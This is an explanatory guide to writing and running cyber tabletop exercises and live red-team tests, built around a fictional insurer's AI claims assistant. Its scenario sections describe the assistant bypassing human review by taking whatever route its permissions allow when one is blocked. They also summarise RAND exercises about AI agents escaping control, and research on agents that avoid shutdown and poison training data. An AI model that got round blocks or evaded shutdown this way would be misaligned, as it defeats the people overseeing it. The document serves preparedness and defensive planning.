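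Simple arithmetic helps check whether the story is plausible. At an average of $400, the group needs 600 successful claims, or 75 a week. That adds one false claim for every forty the assistant already approves, so it could easily go unnoticed. If the writer had set the goal at $5 million, the group would have needed 12,500 claims, and small payments would have risen by about half. Larkfield's finance department would almost certainly notice such an increase, and the players would be right not to believe a story in which it didn't.

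### An AI agent with no known motive

If an AI agent does damage that nobody intended, there is nothing to enter under the template's first heading. The safest course is to leave it blank and describe everything else in detail.

Guru and colleagues faced a similar problem when they designed their risk score. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Their score instead adds up points for the actor's profile, the AI model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Their example is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces working attack software, which is dangerous even though the user intends no harm. The total no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed, but that hardly matters to a scenario writer, who only needs a reason to take an attacker without a motive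 seriously.

The writer can describe the attacker's abilities instead of its motive. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) does this for AI systems that could run cyber operations largely by themselves, listing abilities such as avoiding discovery and shutdown, adapting to changing defences and improving their own capabilities. The writer can turn these into questions about the agent in the scenario. Can it detect that somebody is trying to stop it? Can it start more copies of itself? Does it do better on a second attempt? For many company exercises, the realistic answer to all three will be no, and using that answer will make the scenario more believable.

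The writer then needs to define the task people gave the agent, the systems it can reach and a rule for how it behaves when something blocks it. The players may never learn the rule, but the facilitator must know it, or the agent's behaviour will change to suit the plot.

A second version of the Larkfield story has no fraud group. Managers have told the assistant to cut waiting times, and it starts approving claims it should have passed to a human. Its rule is to take the fastest route its permissions allow, so when somebody closes one route, it uses the next fastest. For the first week the players would see much the same signs as in the fraud version: a gradual rise in small payments and a few puzzled customers. They would have to decide whether to switch the assistant off before they knew if the cause was criminals, a software fault or a badly worded instruction. The writer should leave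 evidence for at least two of these explanations and avoid any hint of malice, because some players will suspect it anyway.

### Outlining the attack

A crime script describes an attack step by step in everyday language. Criminologists developed the technique in the mid-1990s. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, recommends it for cyberattacks because people without technical training can follow it. The writer breaks the crime into actions, decisions and the conditions each step requires, then marks the "choke points" where somebody could stop it.

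Cisco Talos works through a common fraud in which someone in charge of money receives an urgent payment request that seems to come from the boss. The script has seven steps. In the first four the criminals do their research, which includes choosing a victim and a person to impersonate. Then they write the message, deliver it and wait for the victim to pay. Each stage has its own choke points:

- Research: defenders can plant fictitious organisations for the criminals' AI tools to find, then block anyone who writes to them.
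- Writing: AI providers may be able to spot repeated patterns in what the criminals ask for.
- Delivery: email services can limit accounts that suddenly send a lot of mail. Cisco Talos considers this the most effective place to act.
- Payment: the victim's employer can insist on verified purchase orders or delay payments.

The script also shows how AI changes whom criminals target. The research used to take so much time that they mostly went after larger businesses. Once AI does that work, even a small sports club is worth defrauding. The article's author belongs to one that received such a request. The same reasoning applies to Larkfield, because a $400 claim isn't worth a day's work to fake, but a group that can prepare hundreds of them with little effort can make money.

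The script for the fraud on Larkfield could run as follows:

1. The group looks for an insurer that pays small claims quickly. Larkfield can do little about this, as it advertises its speed.
2. It obtains policies, or the details of people who hold them. Identity checks could stop it here.
3. It sends in false claims. Somebody comparing claims with one another might notice a resemblance.
4. The assistant approves them. A human review of a random sample would catch a few.
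5. The money leaves Larkfield. A short delay would give staff time to act.
6. The group sees that the method works and sends more claims. Anyone watching the weekly total could become suspicious.
7. The group leaves. Larkfield can still learn what happened, if it has kept the records.

A script of this kind leaves out how each step works, so nobody can use it as instructions for an attack. It also lacks the detail a technical team needs to know which log to check. For that detail, security staff use MITRE ATT&CK, a database of what real attackers have done. Its tactics are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting into a network, and its techniques are the ways of achieving them.

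In June 2026 Anthropic reported that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that runs an attack by itself, choosing and linking the steps. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists the additions made in version 20 that October, including AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to break into Mexican government systems. A scenario based on an older version may therefore lack the AI-related entries it most needs.

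MITRE ATLAS does the same job for attacks on AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques. Two of the tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK. One covers the attacker's level of access to the model, which matters because someone who can only send it questions has far fewer options than someone who has a copy. The other covers preparation, such as practising on a substitute model. The fraud group would have the lowest level of access, as it can only submit claims and see which ones Larkfield pays.

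| Tool | What it describes | Who can follow it | Where it helps the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime script | The whole crime, as a story | Anyone | The first outline and the points where someone could stop the attack |
| ATT&CK | Separate tactics and techniques against ordinary systems | Security staff | Checking that real attackers do such things |
| ATLAS | Separate tactics and techniques against AI systems | Security and machine-learning staff | Steps that involve the AI model |
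| Attack Flow | A diagram that links techniques, with branches and loops | Technical staff | Working out what the attacker does when something blocks a step |

Attack Flow, also from MITRE, joins the separate techniques into a sequence and can reveal choke points. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts without constant human oversight, to ATLAS techniques, then diagrammed the flow between them to identify which techniques the attackers depended on. Cisco Talos finds such diagrams comprehensive but daunting for people without technical training.

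It makes sense to write the crime script first and add the ATT&CK and ATLAS references afterwards, in the facilitator's copy. A writer who starts from the databases can easily end up with a list of impressive techniques that nobody with the attacker's goals would use in that order. The references are still useful, because a step with no match in either database is either new or made up. ATLAS users can now filter techniques by maturity, which should help separate established attacks from speculative ones.

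### The US government's exercise of June 2024

CISA's AI exercise shows how a scenario writer can compress time and give players unequal knowledge. The agency ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. The scenario's three modules ran from Day 1 to Day 64, but the exercise lasted four hours, so each hour covered an average of about sixteen days. The plot included a fake model release and a poisoned training set, meaning data that someone had tampered with before a model was trained on it. The government players joined in Module 3 and knew nothing of the earlier events.

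The long timeline suits the subject because poisoned data does its harm when people use the finished model, perhaps weeks after the tampering, and by then the staff have moved on to other work. But jumping ahead makes players skip the dull weeks in which a real team might have caught the problem or forgotten about it.

The late arrival of the government players is the best idea in the design. Officials often come late to a company's crisis and know only what the company tells them. In the exercise, the companies' players had to explain the situation to officials whose help they needed, and the officials did not learn anything the players left out. The organisers could therefore test information sharing without writing an inject about it. But the officials missed most of the story and had less chance to learn how the companies had reached their decisions.

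There is little public evidence of how well the exercise worked. CISA's press release quotes participants such as Matt Knight, then head of security at OpenAI, who called security "a team sport" and said the company was proud to have taken part, but press releases rarely describe what went badly. Romans told CyberScoop, more informatively, that part of the task was to establish a shared vocabulary with AI companies that were new to the group. Without one, an exercise can fail because one player uses "incident" for a flaw in a model and another uses it for a break-in.

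The exercise was part of the work on the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. The playbook gives companies that provide, develop or adopt AI guidance on voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents with government and each other, the problem players faced in Module 3. Because sharing is voluntary, a company in a real crisis may follow its lawyers' advice and say nothing, whereas players who have agreed to join an exercise with government officials will probably talk to them. CISA has since archived its announcement of the playbook, with a warning that archived material may not reflect current policy.

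Larkfield could use the late arrival by keeping its chief executive out of the room until a journalist calls. The chief executive would then depend entirely on what the others choose to explain.

### From outline to injects

*AiCEF* (2022), which describes an AI system for writing cyber exercises, sets out the standard way to turn a plot into injects. The writer works in three layers. Events describe the scenario in general terms. Each event has consequences, called incidents, which can affect one another. Players learn about the incidents through injects. At Larkfield, the event is a fraud on small claims. One incident is that innocent policyholders now have false claims on their records, and the inject is a phone call from one of them.

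The third layer is easy to get wrong because the writer knows the whole story and wants to tell it. Players should receive only what they would see in their own jobs. If they are told "Criminals are defrauding the company", they have nothing left to discover. A call from a confused customer is better because somebody has to decide whether it matters.

In a traditional tabletop, the facilitator reads injects aloud or hands them out on paper. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) describes a platform for student exercises that shows injects on each team's screen. It also sends emails from simulated stakeholders, who ask questions or make requests while the incident continues. Teams have to write their replies under time pressure. These emails are more demanding than an announcement because players must decide exactly what to say.

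The writer also decides what triggers each inject. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) distinguishes injects that arrive at a fixed time, such as 20 minutes into the exercise, from those that depend on whether a team has reached a milestone. Milestone injects let the writer adapt the story to what players do, but they can leave part of the plot unused. In Hays and White's example, a team that never scans its network never learns that the attacker has a second way back in. They treat this as a lesson for the review afterwards. But if the exercise is meant to test what happens after that discovery, the writer needs a backup inject that tells the team about the second way in.

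*Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* goes furthest in this direction. The 2026 paper describes a system in which facilitators build the timeline during the exercise, based on how the players behave, to improve the players' weakest skills. Software suggests injects that fit the current situation, and the facilitators select or adjust them. The facilitators used the system in six exercises and said it made their work easier, but their opinion does not show that the players learned more.

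Adaptive injects suit training, while fixed ones are better for research. If Larkfield wants to compare two regional offices, both should receive the same injects at the same times. RAND's nuclear exercises of the 1990s used a scripted opponent for the same reason.

### Using language models to write the scenario

Language models save time in scenario writing. In the *AiCEF* study, an expert with AI help wrote a better scenario 33% faster. The AI alone did about as well as a novice planner, and a person had to fix conflicting information in its output. The study appeared in November 2022, so current models would probably do better.

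More recent work suggests that generated material can match what experts write. Expert red-teamers spent up to 30 person-months creating two attack paths, the technical sequences that attackers would follow, for a three-day exercise in 2025 on defending critical infrastructure. *AEGIS* (2026) presents a system that helps generate such paths. At a large defence exercise, its paths received ratings comparable to those of human-written paths for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. These ratings are good evidence that the paths were convincing, but weaker evidence of learning, because people often misjudge how much they have learned.

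A convincing scenario can still describe something that does not work. *ScenarioForge* (2026) tested this for cyber ranges, where software has to build the network that the scenario describes. The system built 41 of 50 exercises when it used a language model's output directly, and all 50 when it limited the model to existing resources and checked the results. With this support, a smaller model that anyone can download did as well as a leading commercial one, so the checks seem to matter more than the choice of model.

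In a tabletop, no software will reject a generated inject that mentions an alarm Larkfield does not own, and a player will point out the mistake in front of everyone. Someone who knows the company must compare every inject with the company's real systems, job titles and opening hours. The Center for Internet Security adds that a model needs detailed data and prompts to produce anything useful. A bare request tends to yield a story without a proper timeline. A company may not want to send an outside service the details that would improve the story, such as who can stop a payment. That is a good reason to consider a model that runs on the company's own computers.

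Reproducing famous attacks is a weak test of a scenario writer. *Evaluating ASCERT* tested whether a system that generates exercises for cyber ranges could reproduce the attacks on Colonial Pipeline, Equifax and SolarWinds, and whether it gave consistent results when run repeatedly on the same input. The evaluation found that the scenarios were varied and appropriate to their context. But the evaluators had given the system source material on these attacks, so the result shows that it can retell a documented attack, whereas Larkfield needs a scenario for one it has not yet experienced.

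Language models may be more useful for rehearsing a scenario than for writing one. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system in which language models can write injects, play the participants and decide what happens next. Snow Globe simulated a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people might need twenty minutes or more. The weaker results were repetitive from one move to the next or included plans that the players had never made.

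Hogan and Brennen also ran an invented crisis between two countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. They changed only a sentence describing each leader's priorities.

| Leaders | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Both put peace first | 1 of 20 |
| One puts peace first, one accepts war | 4 of 20 |
| Both accept war | 14 of 20 |

Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the exact proportions, and the experiment doesn't show that real leaders would act this way. But one sentence about an attacker's aims can change the outcome, so it deserves as much care as the plot. A scenario writer could also run a draft many times to see which routes simulated players take, then prepare injects for the ones nobody had thought of. If twenty runs all end in the same place, the plot might leave the players no real choice.

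### Larkfield's six injects

Before the exercise, the organisers write down the finding they expect from each inject. It should be a specific prediction that could be wrong. "The team will discuss communication" is useless because it is bound to come true. "The call centre will close the complaint without telling the fraud team" might not happen, and Larkfield would learn something either way.

| Story time | Inject | Question | Expected finding |
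|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | The weekly report shows that small payments are up 2.5% and customers are happier than ever | Does anyone look into good news? | Managers take the rise as a success, because nobody is responsible for the total |
| Day 12 | A policyholder calls about a letter confirming a claim that she never made | Does the call reach the fraud team? | The call centre corrects her record and closes the complaint |
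| Day 19 | A claims handler finds several approved claims that look oddly alike and asks whether to stop automatic approval | Who may switch it off? | Three departments each believe that the decision belongs to another |
| Day 22 | The AI supplier reports no fault and asks for the assistant's records from the first week | Can Larkfield reconstruct what happened? | The company has already deleted them |
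| Day 23 | A journalist asks how much the company has lost and wants an answer by five o'clock; the chief executive joins, knowing nothing | Can the team explain what it knows and what it doesn't? | The draft statement gives a figure that nobody can support |
| Day 30 | Automatic approval is off, the false claims have stopped, and 1,800 honest customers are waiting for money | What would justify switching it back on? | Larkfield has a way to stop the assistant but no conditions for restarting it |

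The injects are based on the gaps that the checklist left open. The first two are about the unwatched total and the people who might notice the fraud some other way. The third is about who has the authority to stop payments. The fourth depends on the two-week limit on records, since the claims from the first week are more than two weeks old by Day 22. No inject explains how the false claims got past the assistant. The players can answer every question without that detail, and leaving it out means a leaked copy would be of little use to a real fraud group.

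The last inject assumes that the players have switched off automatic approval. If they have not done so by Day 30, the facilitator uses a substitute in which the finance department has estimated the loss at $130,000, the false claims are still arriving, and the board wants to know within the hour why the assistant is still paying them.

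## Running a tabletop exercise and grading the response

The organisers of a tabletop exercise want players to think hard about a difficult choice, which sometimes takes a nudge, but they also want an accurate record of what the players would have done without one. They therefore usually assign the nudging and the recording to different people.

### Who does what in the room

FEMA makes the facilitator responsible for keeping players focused on the exercise's objectives and covering every issue in the time allowed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds in its exercise methodology (2026) that facilitators should guide players without leading them to a predetermined outcome, and should know beforehand when to step in and when to let them struggle.

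A facilitator can easily give away the answer with a question that sounds neutral. Suppose Larkfield's players have just heard about the policyholder who received a letter about a claim she never made. The inject tests whether anyone thinks of the fraud team, and "Who else would you tell?" hints that someone is missing. "What happens to her complaint next?" is safer because it doesn't suggest that anyone else needs to be told.

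Facilitators also slow down groups that agree too quickly. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 exercises for 743 trainees, mostly students, on a platform that delivers injects automatically. Thirteen of the exercises ran without an instructor. The researchers concluded that this can work for some formats, but that a discussion exercise loses its value when nobody is there to bring out disagreement. Their conclusion is a judgment from experience, but it is believable because software can record a team's answer and still won't detect that a junior member looked unhappy with it.

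An expert briefer explains the technical situation and takes questions, so the facilitator does not have to improvise facts about computer networks. The briefer must share only what the characters' staff would know at that point in the story. If a Larkfield manager asks on Day 12 whether criminals are behind the odd claims, the briefer should answer that nobody knows yet.

The players should be the people who would handle the real incident and have the authority to make decisions. For a company, Hays and White list the usual players as an incident commander, security and helpdesk staff, lawyers, human resources, communications and a senior leader. Larkfield would add its claims, finance and fraud departments. If a deputy replaces the director who can stop payments, the exercise tests the deputy's guess about what the director would decide.

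FEMA separates the note taker, who writes down what people say, from the evaluator, who knows the subject and judges the performance. ENISA tells observers to stay out of the discussion even when players make mistakes. In a small company, one person can both take notes and evaluate, but the facilitator should not be the one grading, because they would be judging a discussion they had steered.

### Length, turns and what to reveal

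A short exercise attracts busy people and is easy to repeat, but it can feel rushed. Vykopal and colleagues cite six ransomware exercises of 20 to 70 minutes, whose 90 participants, all decision-makers, found them valuable but too short. Larkfield has six injects, so a two-hour session with a 15-minute opening briefing and a 20-minute closing discussion would leave about 14 minutes for each. A third hour would raise that to about 24 minutes, which is probably the minimum for an argument between three departments.

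Many exercises, like RAND's nuclear exercises of the 1990s, divide the story into turns, with a decision at the end of each. A second turn is useful because it can undermine the assumptions behind the first decision. In the first turn of RAND's exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, the government's backing for the developer of the misused AI model gave ministers some leverage over the company. The second turn made that leverage useless by introducing an equally capable rival model that anyone could download.

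The organisers must also decide how much to tell the players at the start. Withholding the cause of an incident makes players act under realistic uncertainty, but they can end up spending the session guessing the cause. In the European exercises, officials had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. RAND treats this as a gap in government planning. It could also mean that a briefing was too thin, so evaluators should note whether players kept asking for facts that real ministers would have had.

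At the end, the facilitator can ask the players what they would change about their first decisions. This identifies the choices that rested on a wrong guess. By then, however, everyone knows how the scenario turned out, and people tend to remember having been more doubtful than they were. The players should therefore write down their decisions and reasons before the second turn begins.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

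Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario about an AI system that has escaped human control. RAND held them over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours, was designed for 10 to 16 players and required no preparation. The players played the president's most senior security officials. The facilitator played the national security adviser who had called the meeting, a useful choice because the adviser can press the others for a decision without the facilitator leaving the role.

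In turn 1, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players advise the president on a response. In turn 2, a week later, the government has confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what to do now.

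The main finding is that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and that the responses were incompatible.

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
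| A rogue AI agent | Locking down networks fast enough to stop it spreading | Partner whose rapid cooperation is needed |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The other two responses conflict much less, since both involve working with China and other countries. A president in this position would therefore need to know reliably whether China carried out the attack, well before having a full account of it.

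Players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which they would take whoever was responsible. They identified three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

The label is a little generous, because isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who depends on it, and the players wanted estimates of the economic damage that emergency measures would do. In every run they also questioned whether the government could order a wide shutdown of networked machines at all. The list is most useful for preparing measures in advance, when there is time to find out what damage they would do.

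Smith and colleagues often state in how many runs an issue came up, which helps readers weigh it. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. In two runs, players discussed the public's role and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be infected. Only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response. That may be the most valuable remark in the series, because the other groups' plans relied on those networks too.

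The groups were small and very different from one another.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Analysts from RAND and elsewhere made up 33 of the 50 players. The third group consisted mostly of junior analysts, while the fourth came entirely from government. A conclusion shared by such different groups is less likely to reflect one profession's habits. But nobody can say what caused any difference between groups, because the team also made small changes to the scenario and the players' options based on earlier runs. Those changes are sensible if the aim is a better discussion, but if the fourth group was more decisive than the first, the reason could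 be its members' experience or the improved options.

The exercise also had no comparison group, which matters most for the main finding. The players said they needed to know the attacker's identity, but the designers had withheld it, which made that result very likely. The incompatibility of the responses is more informative because the players worked that out for themselves. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might have a way to identify the attacker quickly. If only some groups had it, RAND could see whether it changes their decisions or only speeds them up.

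The findings also depended on the observers' judgment. Notetakers recorded what players asked for and capabilities that the discussion only implied would be useful. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then picked out the key issues. Some interpretation is unavoidable with eight hours of conversation, but a reader cannot always separate the players' views from the analysts'. If each player had written down a suspected attacker and a preferred response after turn 1, RAND would have had 50 answers to count.

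Girven, a RAND researcher, says the programme aims for preparedness rather than prediction, and the exercises meet that standard fairly well. They produced questions that a government can investigate now, such as which machines it could shut down and whom it would call in Beijing. They are not evidence of how likely such an attack is, since the team chose to emphasise loss of control because of the possible scale of the harm. The programme has since grown, and another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants on AI-generated biological threats. More runs increase the chance of hearing a rare good idea, but they do not replace a comparison group.

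### Ratings and times

RAND used its exercises to explore an open question, so there was no correct response to grade against. Larkfield already knows what it wants its staff to do, so its evaluators can compare that with what staff say during the exercise.

Under HSEEP, FEMA's exercise doctrine, evaluators work from an exercise evaluation guide, a form that lists the tasks to watch for under each objective. The guide includes a target that specifies a critical task, the required scale and a time limit. FEMA's example is to assess, contain and start cleaning up a given number of chemical releases within a given time. For Larkfield, a target might be to stop automatic approval of all claims up to $500 within four hours of a credible report of fraud. Evaluators record what they observe, then choose one of four ratings.

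| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Performed without challenges | The players achieved the objective, followed the relevant plans and rules, and did not harm other work or create safety risks |
| Performed with some challenges | The same, but the evaluator saw ways to be more effective or efficient |
| Performed with major challenges | The players achieved the objective, but they harmed other work, created safety risks or departed from plans or rules |
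| Unable to be performed | The players did not achieve the objective |

The scale is useful because it separates achieving an objective from achieving it well. If a team stops a fraud by shutting down the whole company, it has achieved its objective, and an evaluator can use the third rating to record the damage.

Times are a helpful addition, as they leave less to opinion. Three are worth recording:

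- Time to detect runs from the first sign that players could have noticed until somebody treats it as a possible problem. In ENISA's example of a fake email, it runs from the moment of sending to the first report.
- Time to escalate runs from detection until a person with the authority to act knows about it.
- Time to decide runs from then until that person gives an order.

Story time and real time are easy to confuse in a tabletop. Larkfield's story jumps from Day 12 to Day 19. If the players first suspect fraud at the Day 19 inject, their time to detect, counted from the first sign on Day 8, is eleven days, but much of that comes from the writer's timetable. The notetaker should instead record which inject aroused suspicion and how many minutes the players spent discussing each decision. Even these figures need cautious interpretation. ENISA warns against overanalysing datasets with fewer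 than 30 data points, and Larkfield has six injects.

Hays and White propose scoring the team by rating its skills, knowledge, resources, cohesion, adaptability and experience from 1 to 10 each, then dividing the total by the maximum of 60. In their example, an established cloud-computing team scores 50, or 0.83, and a team that has just bought new software scores 28, or 0.47. The score could help a company decide which team needs an exercise soonest, but it is a poor substitute for grading the response, because a highly qualified team may have nobody authorized to stop a payment.

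### Grading two tasks at Larkfield

The first task is to pass the policyholder's complaint to the fraud team within one working day. When the players hear about her call, the call-centre manager says that staff would apologise, correct her record and close the complaint. Nobody mentions the fraud team until a week later in the story. Both evaluators rate the task "unable to be performed". The organisers had predicted this in writing, so they can be fairly confident that the gap is real and that they didn't spot it only in hindsight.

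The second task is to stop automatic approval within four hours of a credible fraud report. A claims handler reports suspected fraud, and the players argue for 25 minutes about who should decide. Then the head of claims announces that IT will switch off automatic approval that afternoon, three hours after the report on the scenario's clock. Nobody thinks to warn the call centre, which will soon hear from customers whose money has not arrived.

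One evaluator chooses "performed with some challenges" because the order came within four hours and covered every small claim, and the argument showed only that the company could be quicker. The other chooses "performed with major challenges" because the decision left the call centre unprepared and no document gave the head of claims the authority to make it. The first evaluator replies that the decision can't count as a departure from the plan, because there was no plan.

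The second rating fits the definitions better, since the harm to the call centre alone justifies it. An even harsher reading is possible, because nobody in the room knew whether IT could switch off automatic approval without the supplier's help, so the players had only stated an intention. The organisers can prevent some of these disputes by deciding beforehand whether a missing plan counts against the players and what evidence shows that an order would have worked. The evaluators should still rate separately before they talk, and the report should keep both ratings where they differ.

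Trained people disagree even when the material is easier to judge than a live argument. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, three researchers used a written codebook to sort students' emails into six categories by the kind of thinking they required, and could reread each email. Agreement between pairs of researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two evaluators gave the same rating 70% of the time, and chance alone would produce 30%, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.57. Researchers often accept values of around 0.6, but at that level a change of one grade between two years' exercises may reflect only a change of evaluator.

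Averaging the ratings makes the problem worse. The evaluation template from the Secure Community Network (2024), which advises Jewish organisations in North America on security, bases the overall rating on the average of the points. If the four ratings are worth four points down to one, the first evaluator's results at Larkfield are 1 and 3, an average of 2. A company that performed both tasks with major challenges would also average 2, even though its fraud team would have received the complaint, so Larkfield's board needs to see the two ratings separately.

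### From the discussion to the after-action report

Players usually discuss the exercise as soon as it ends, in a session called a hotwash. ENISA recommends a second session, a coldwash, days or weeks later, when people have had time to think. Busy teams can easily skip the coldwash, but it gives anyone who did not want to contradict a director in public another chance to speak. Facilitators and evaluators also hold their own debrief to compare notes.

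The evaluators then work out why things went wrong. FEMA recommends that they ask what caused each problem, then what caused that cause, until they reach something the organisation can change. At Larkfield, the complaint did not reach the fraud team because the call centre closed it. Staff closed it because their software offers only "resolved" and "unresolved", and managers measure them on resolved calls. Telling staff to be more alert would not change the software or how managers measure them.

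The draft after-action report sets out strengths and areas for improvement, and participants meet to check the findings and agree on corrective actions. Each action needs an owner and a deadline. FEMA also wants actions to be specific and measurable, but an action can meet all these requirements without fixing the problem. In FEMA's own model example, a fictional city finds that its organisations are confused about who does what after a chemical spill and resolves to hold a seminar by a certain date, which it could do without clearing up the confusion. A better action for Larkfield would be for the operations director to name, by 1 March, a duty manager who is authorised to stop automatic approval at any hour, and for someone to phone that manager one Sunday in April to check that the arrangement works.

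Some organisations write these reports because they have to. Certain FEMA grants require state, local and tribal governments to submit exercise documents, and in June 2026 FEMA asked to keep collecting them. FEMA estimates that 253 respondents will make 471 submissions a year, taking 14,458 hours in total, or about 31 hours per submission (Federal Register, 2026). These figures cover preparedness plans and requests for exercise support as well as after-action reports. Such a requirement produces a record, but a government that mainly wants to satisfy its funder has little reason to describe an embarrassing failure in detail.

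### Whether exercises improve later performance

There is little evidence that tabletop exercises help people handle a real cyber incident better. Most research measures whether participants liked the exercise or how well they did during it.

ENISA recommends judging exercises with the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: participants' reactions, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results. Evidence is scarce above the first level. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) identified 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail. The research dealt mainly with exercises that did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned. An organisation that followed ENISA's suggestions for the fourth level, which include tracking participation and gathering more feedback, still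 would not know whether it had dealt with an attack more quickly.

Newer studies have improved data collection more than the evidence of lasting benefit. In a 2026 paper, Vykopal and colleagues gave trainees questionnaires after each event and held discussions with eight instructors in total. They report better engagement and collaboration and faster feedback than with traditional teaching. These classroom results are encouraging but don't show how trainees would handle a real breach. The paper's survey of recent work also shows that the field is young. One team tested a ransomware negotiation exercise on five people, another proposed building exercises around crime scripts but did not evaluate the idea, and a third was still waiting for ethics approval to begin evaluating its work.

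*Multimodal Analytics* has the most detailed measurements. It covers 23 teams with 76 learners in five exercise sessions in late 2024, and examines which factors predicted whether a team would complete a task. Teams did better when their emails matched the kind of thinking the task required. An example of a mismatch is asking a colleague to send some records when the situation called for an open-ended investigation. Each step of mismatch was associated with about 35% lower odds of success, but the match explained very little of the variation in outcomes. A statistical model that used the wording of the emails and the platform's activity logs predicted completion much better. Given one completed and one uncompleted task, it would rank the completed one higher about 80% of the time.

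That could help instructors notice a struggling team early enough to step in. It would be less useful in Larkfield's meeting room, because the study left out spoken conversation, which makes up most of a traditional tabletop. The study also defined success as completing tasks within the exercise, so it cannot show whether the skill lasted.

Research on security training in general does not settle the question either. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* notes many contradictory findings about how best to change employees' behaviour.

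ENISA recommends replaying an exercise to test whether the fixes have worked. A replay can reveal that a fix has failed, but a better score is harder to interpret, because players who already know the plot have also learned what evaluators like to hear. After designing a foresight exercise for EU diplomats, the German foreign policy institute DGAP (2021) similarly concluded that policymakers who take part in such exercises routinely learn to manipulate the outcome and use the exercises to reinforce their existing aims.

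Exercises are still useful for finding specific gaps. Larkfield's would reveal that complaints do not reach the fraud team, and the company can fix that whether or not anyone's skills improve. It is much easier to show that an exercise found a gap than that it made people better at handling crises, and finding gaps is the stronger reason to hold one.

An organisation with many branches could also test the larger claim at modest cost. It would draw lots to decide which branches hold the exercise in spring and which in autumn. In summer, a tester posing as a customer would phone every branch to dispute a claim, and the organisation would compare how many complaints from each group reached the fraud team. The branch managers would need to agree to the test in advance without knowing the date, and the staff answering the phones would not know the call was a test.

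## Running a live red-team test from a threat scenario

In a live test, the red team carries out the scenario against an organisation's real systems, usually without the defenders' knowledge. The scenario's writer has much less control than in a tabletop. Larkfield's facilitator could announce that small payments had risen by 2.5% and then jump to Day 12. A live team would have to get false claims approved, wait for the money and see whether anyone noticed. The test needs no injects, because the attack leaves its own evidence, but it does need firm limits, because a mistake could hold up payments to real customers.

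European financial regulators have published detailed rules for such tests. The Netherlands began in February 2016 with a scheme called TIBER (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), and an EU-wide version, TIBER-EU, followed in May 2018 (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made this kind of test compulsory for many large financial institutions. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that DORA and its technical standards, which are legally binding, set out what a test must achieve, while TIBER-EU gives non-binding guidance on how to do it.

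The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details. It covers systemically important banks, central securities depositories, the largest insurers, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, among others. Authorities can exempt an institution whose risks do not justify a test. The rest must run a test at least every three years, though the ECB can change the interval for the large banks it supervises.

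| Stage | Time allowed | What the institution has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | An approved scope and contracts with the outside specialists |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | A report on likely attackers, with at least three scenarios |
| Attack planning | About 2 to 3 weeks | A plan for each scenario, with limits on what the red team may do |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | A log of the red team's actions |
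| Joint review | Up to 10 weeks | Reports by both teams, and a replay of the attack |
| Final reports | Up to 8 weeks after the authority accepts both teams' reports | A summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses |

If the attack takes the minimum time and everything else takes the maximum allowed, the test lasts 62 to 65 weeks, plus the time the authority needs for its checks.

### Choosing targets and scenarios

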